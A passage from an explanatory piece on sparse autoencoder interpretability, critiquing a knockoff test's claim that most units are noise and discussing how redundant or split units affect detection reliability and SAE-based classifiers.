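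The test shows only which units are relevant to one task, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. A unit that responds to Arabic text or to the names of actors can be accurate and still be useless for judging whether a review is positive.

Redundancy makes the result even harder to interpret. The knockoff method counts a unit as useless if it adds nothing once the other units are known. Two exact copies of an excellent sentiment unit would both count as useless, because each is unnecessary given the other. Some of the rejected units may therefore carry a lot of information about sentiment.

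The 10% limit also depends on a good model of how the units vary together. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which fits poorly when activations are often exactly zero. The test included only very active units, so it provides no evidence about dead ones.

### Can redundancy make readings more reliable?

If two units represent the same concept, a reader who loses or overlooks one still has the other, but together they detect more cases than one alone only if they differ enough to make different mistakes. Suppose each of two detectors finds 80% of cases. If they miss cases independently, at least one of them will fire on 96%. Exact copies have the same filter and bias, so they miss the same cases and together still find only 80%.

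Split and absorbed features can help in this way. In the example above, a detector that fires when either the "starts with S" unit or the "short" unit fires would find every case. But the reader has to know that the two units belong together, which is hard to tell from the label "short".

Some evidence suggests that using many units works better than relying on a few. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites a study in which classifiers using all of an SAE's units beat the baselines on safety-related data. But the SAE classifiers also combined information from several tokens and reduced each activation to on or off, while the baselines used only one token, so the study doesn't show that redundancy caused the improvement. A better test would use the same tokens for both and remove near-copies from the SAE to see whether accuracy falls.
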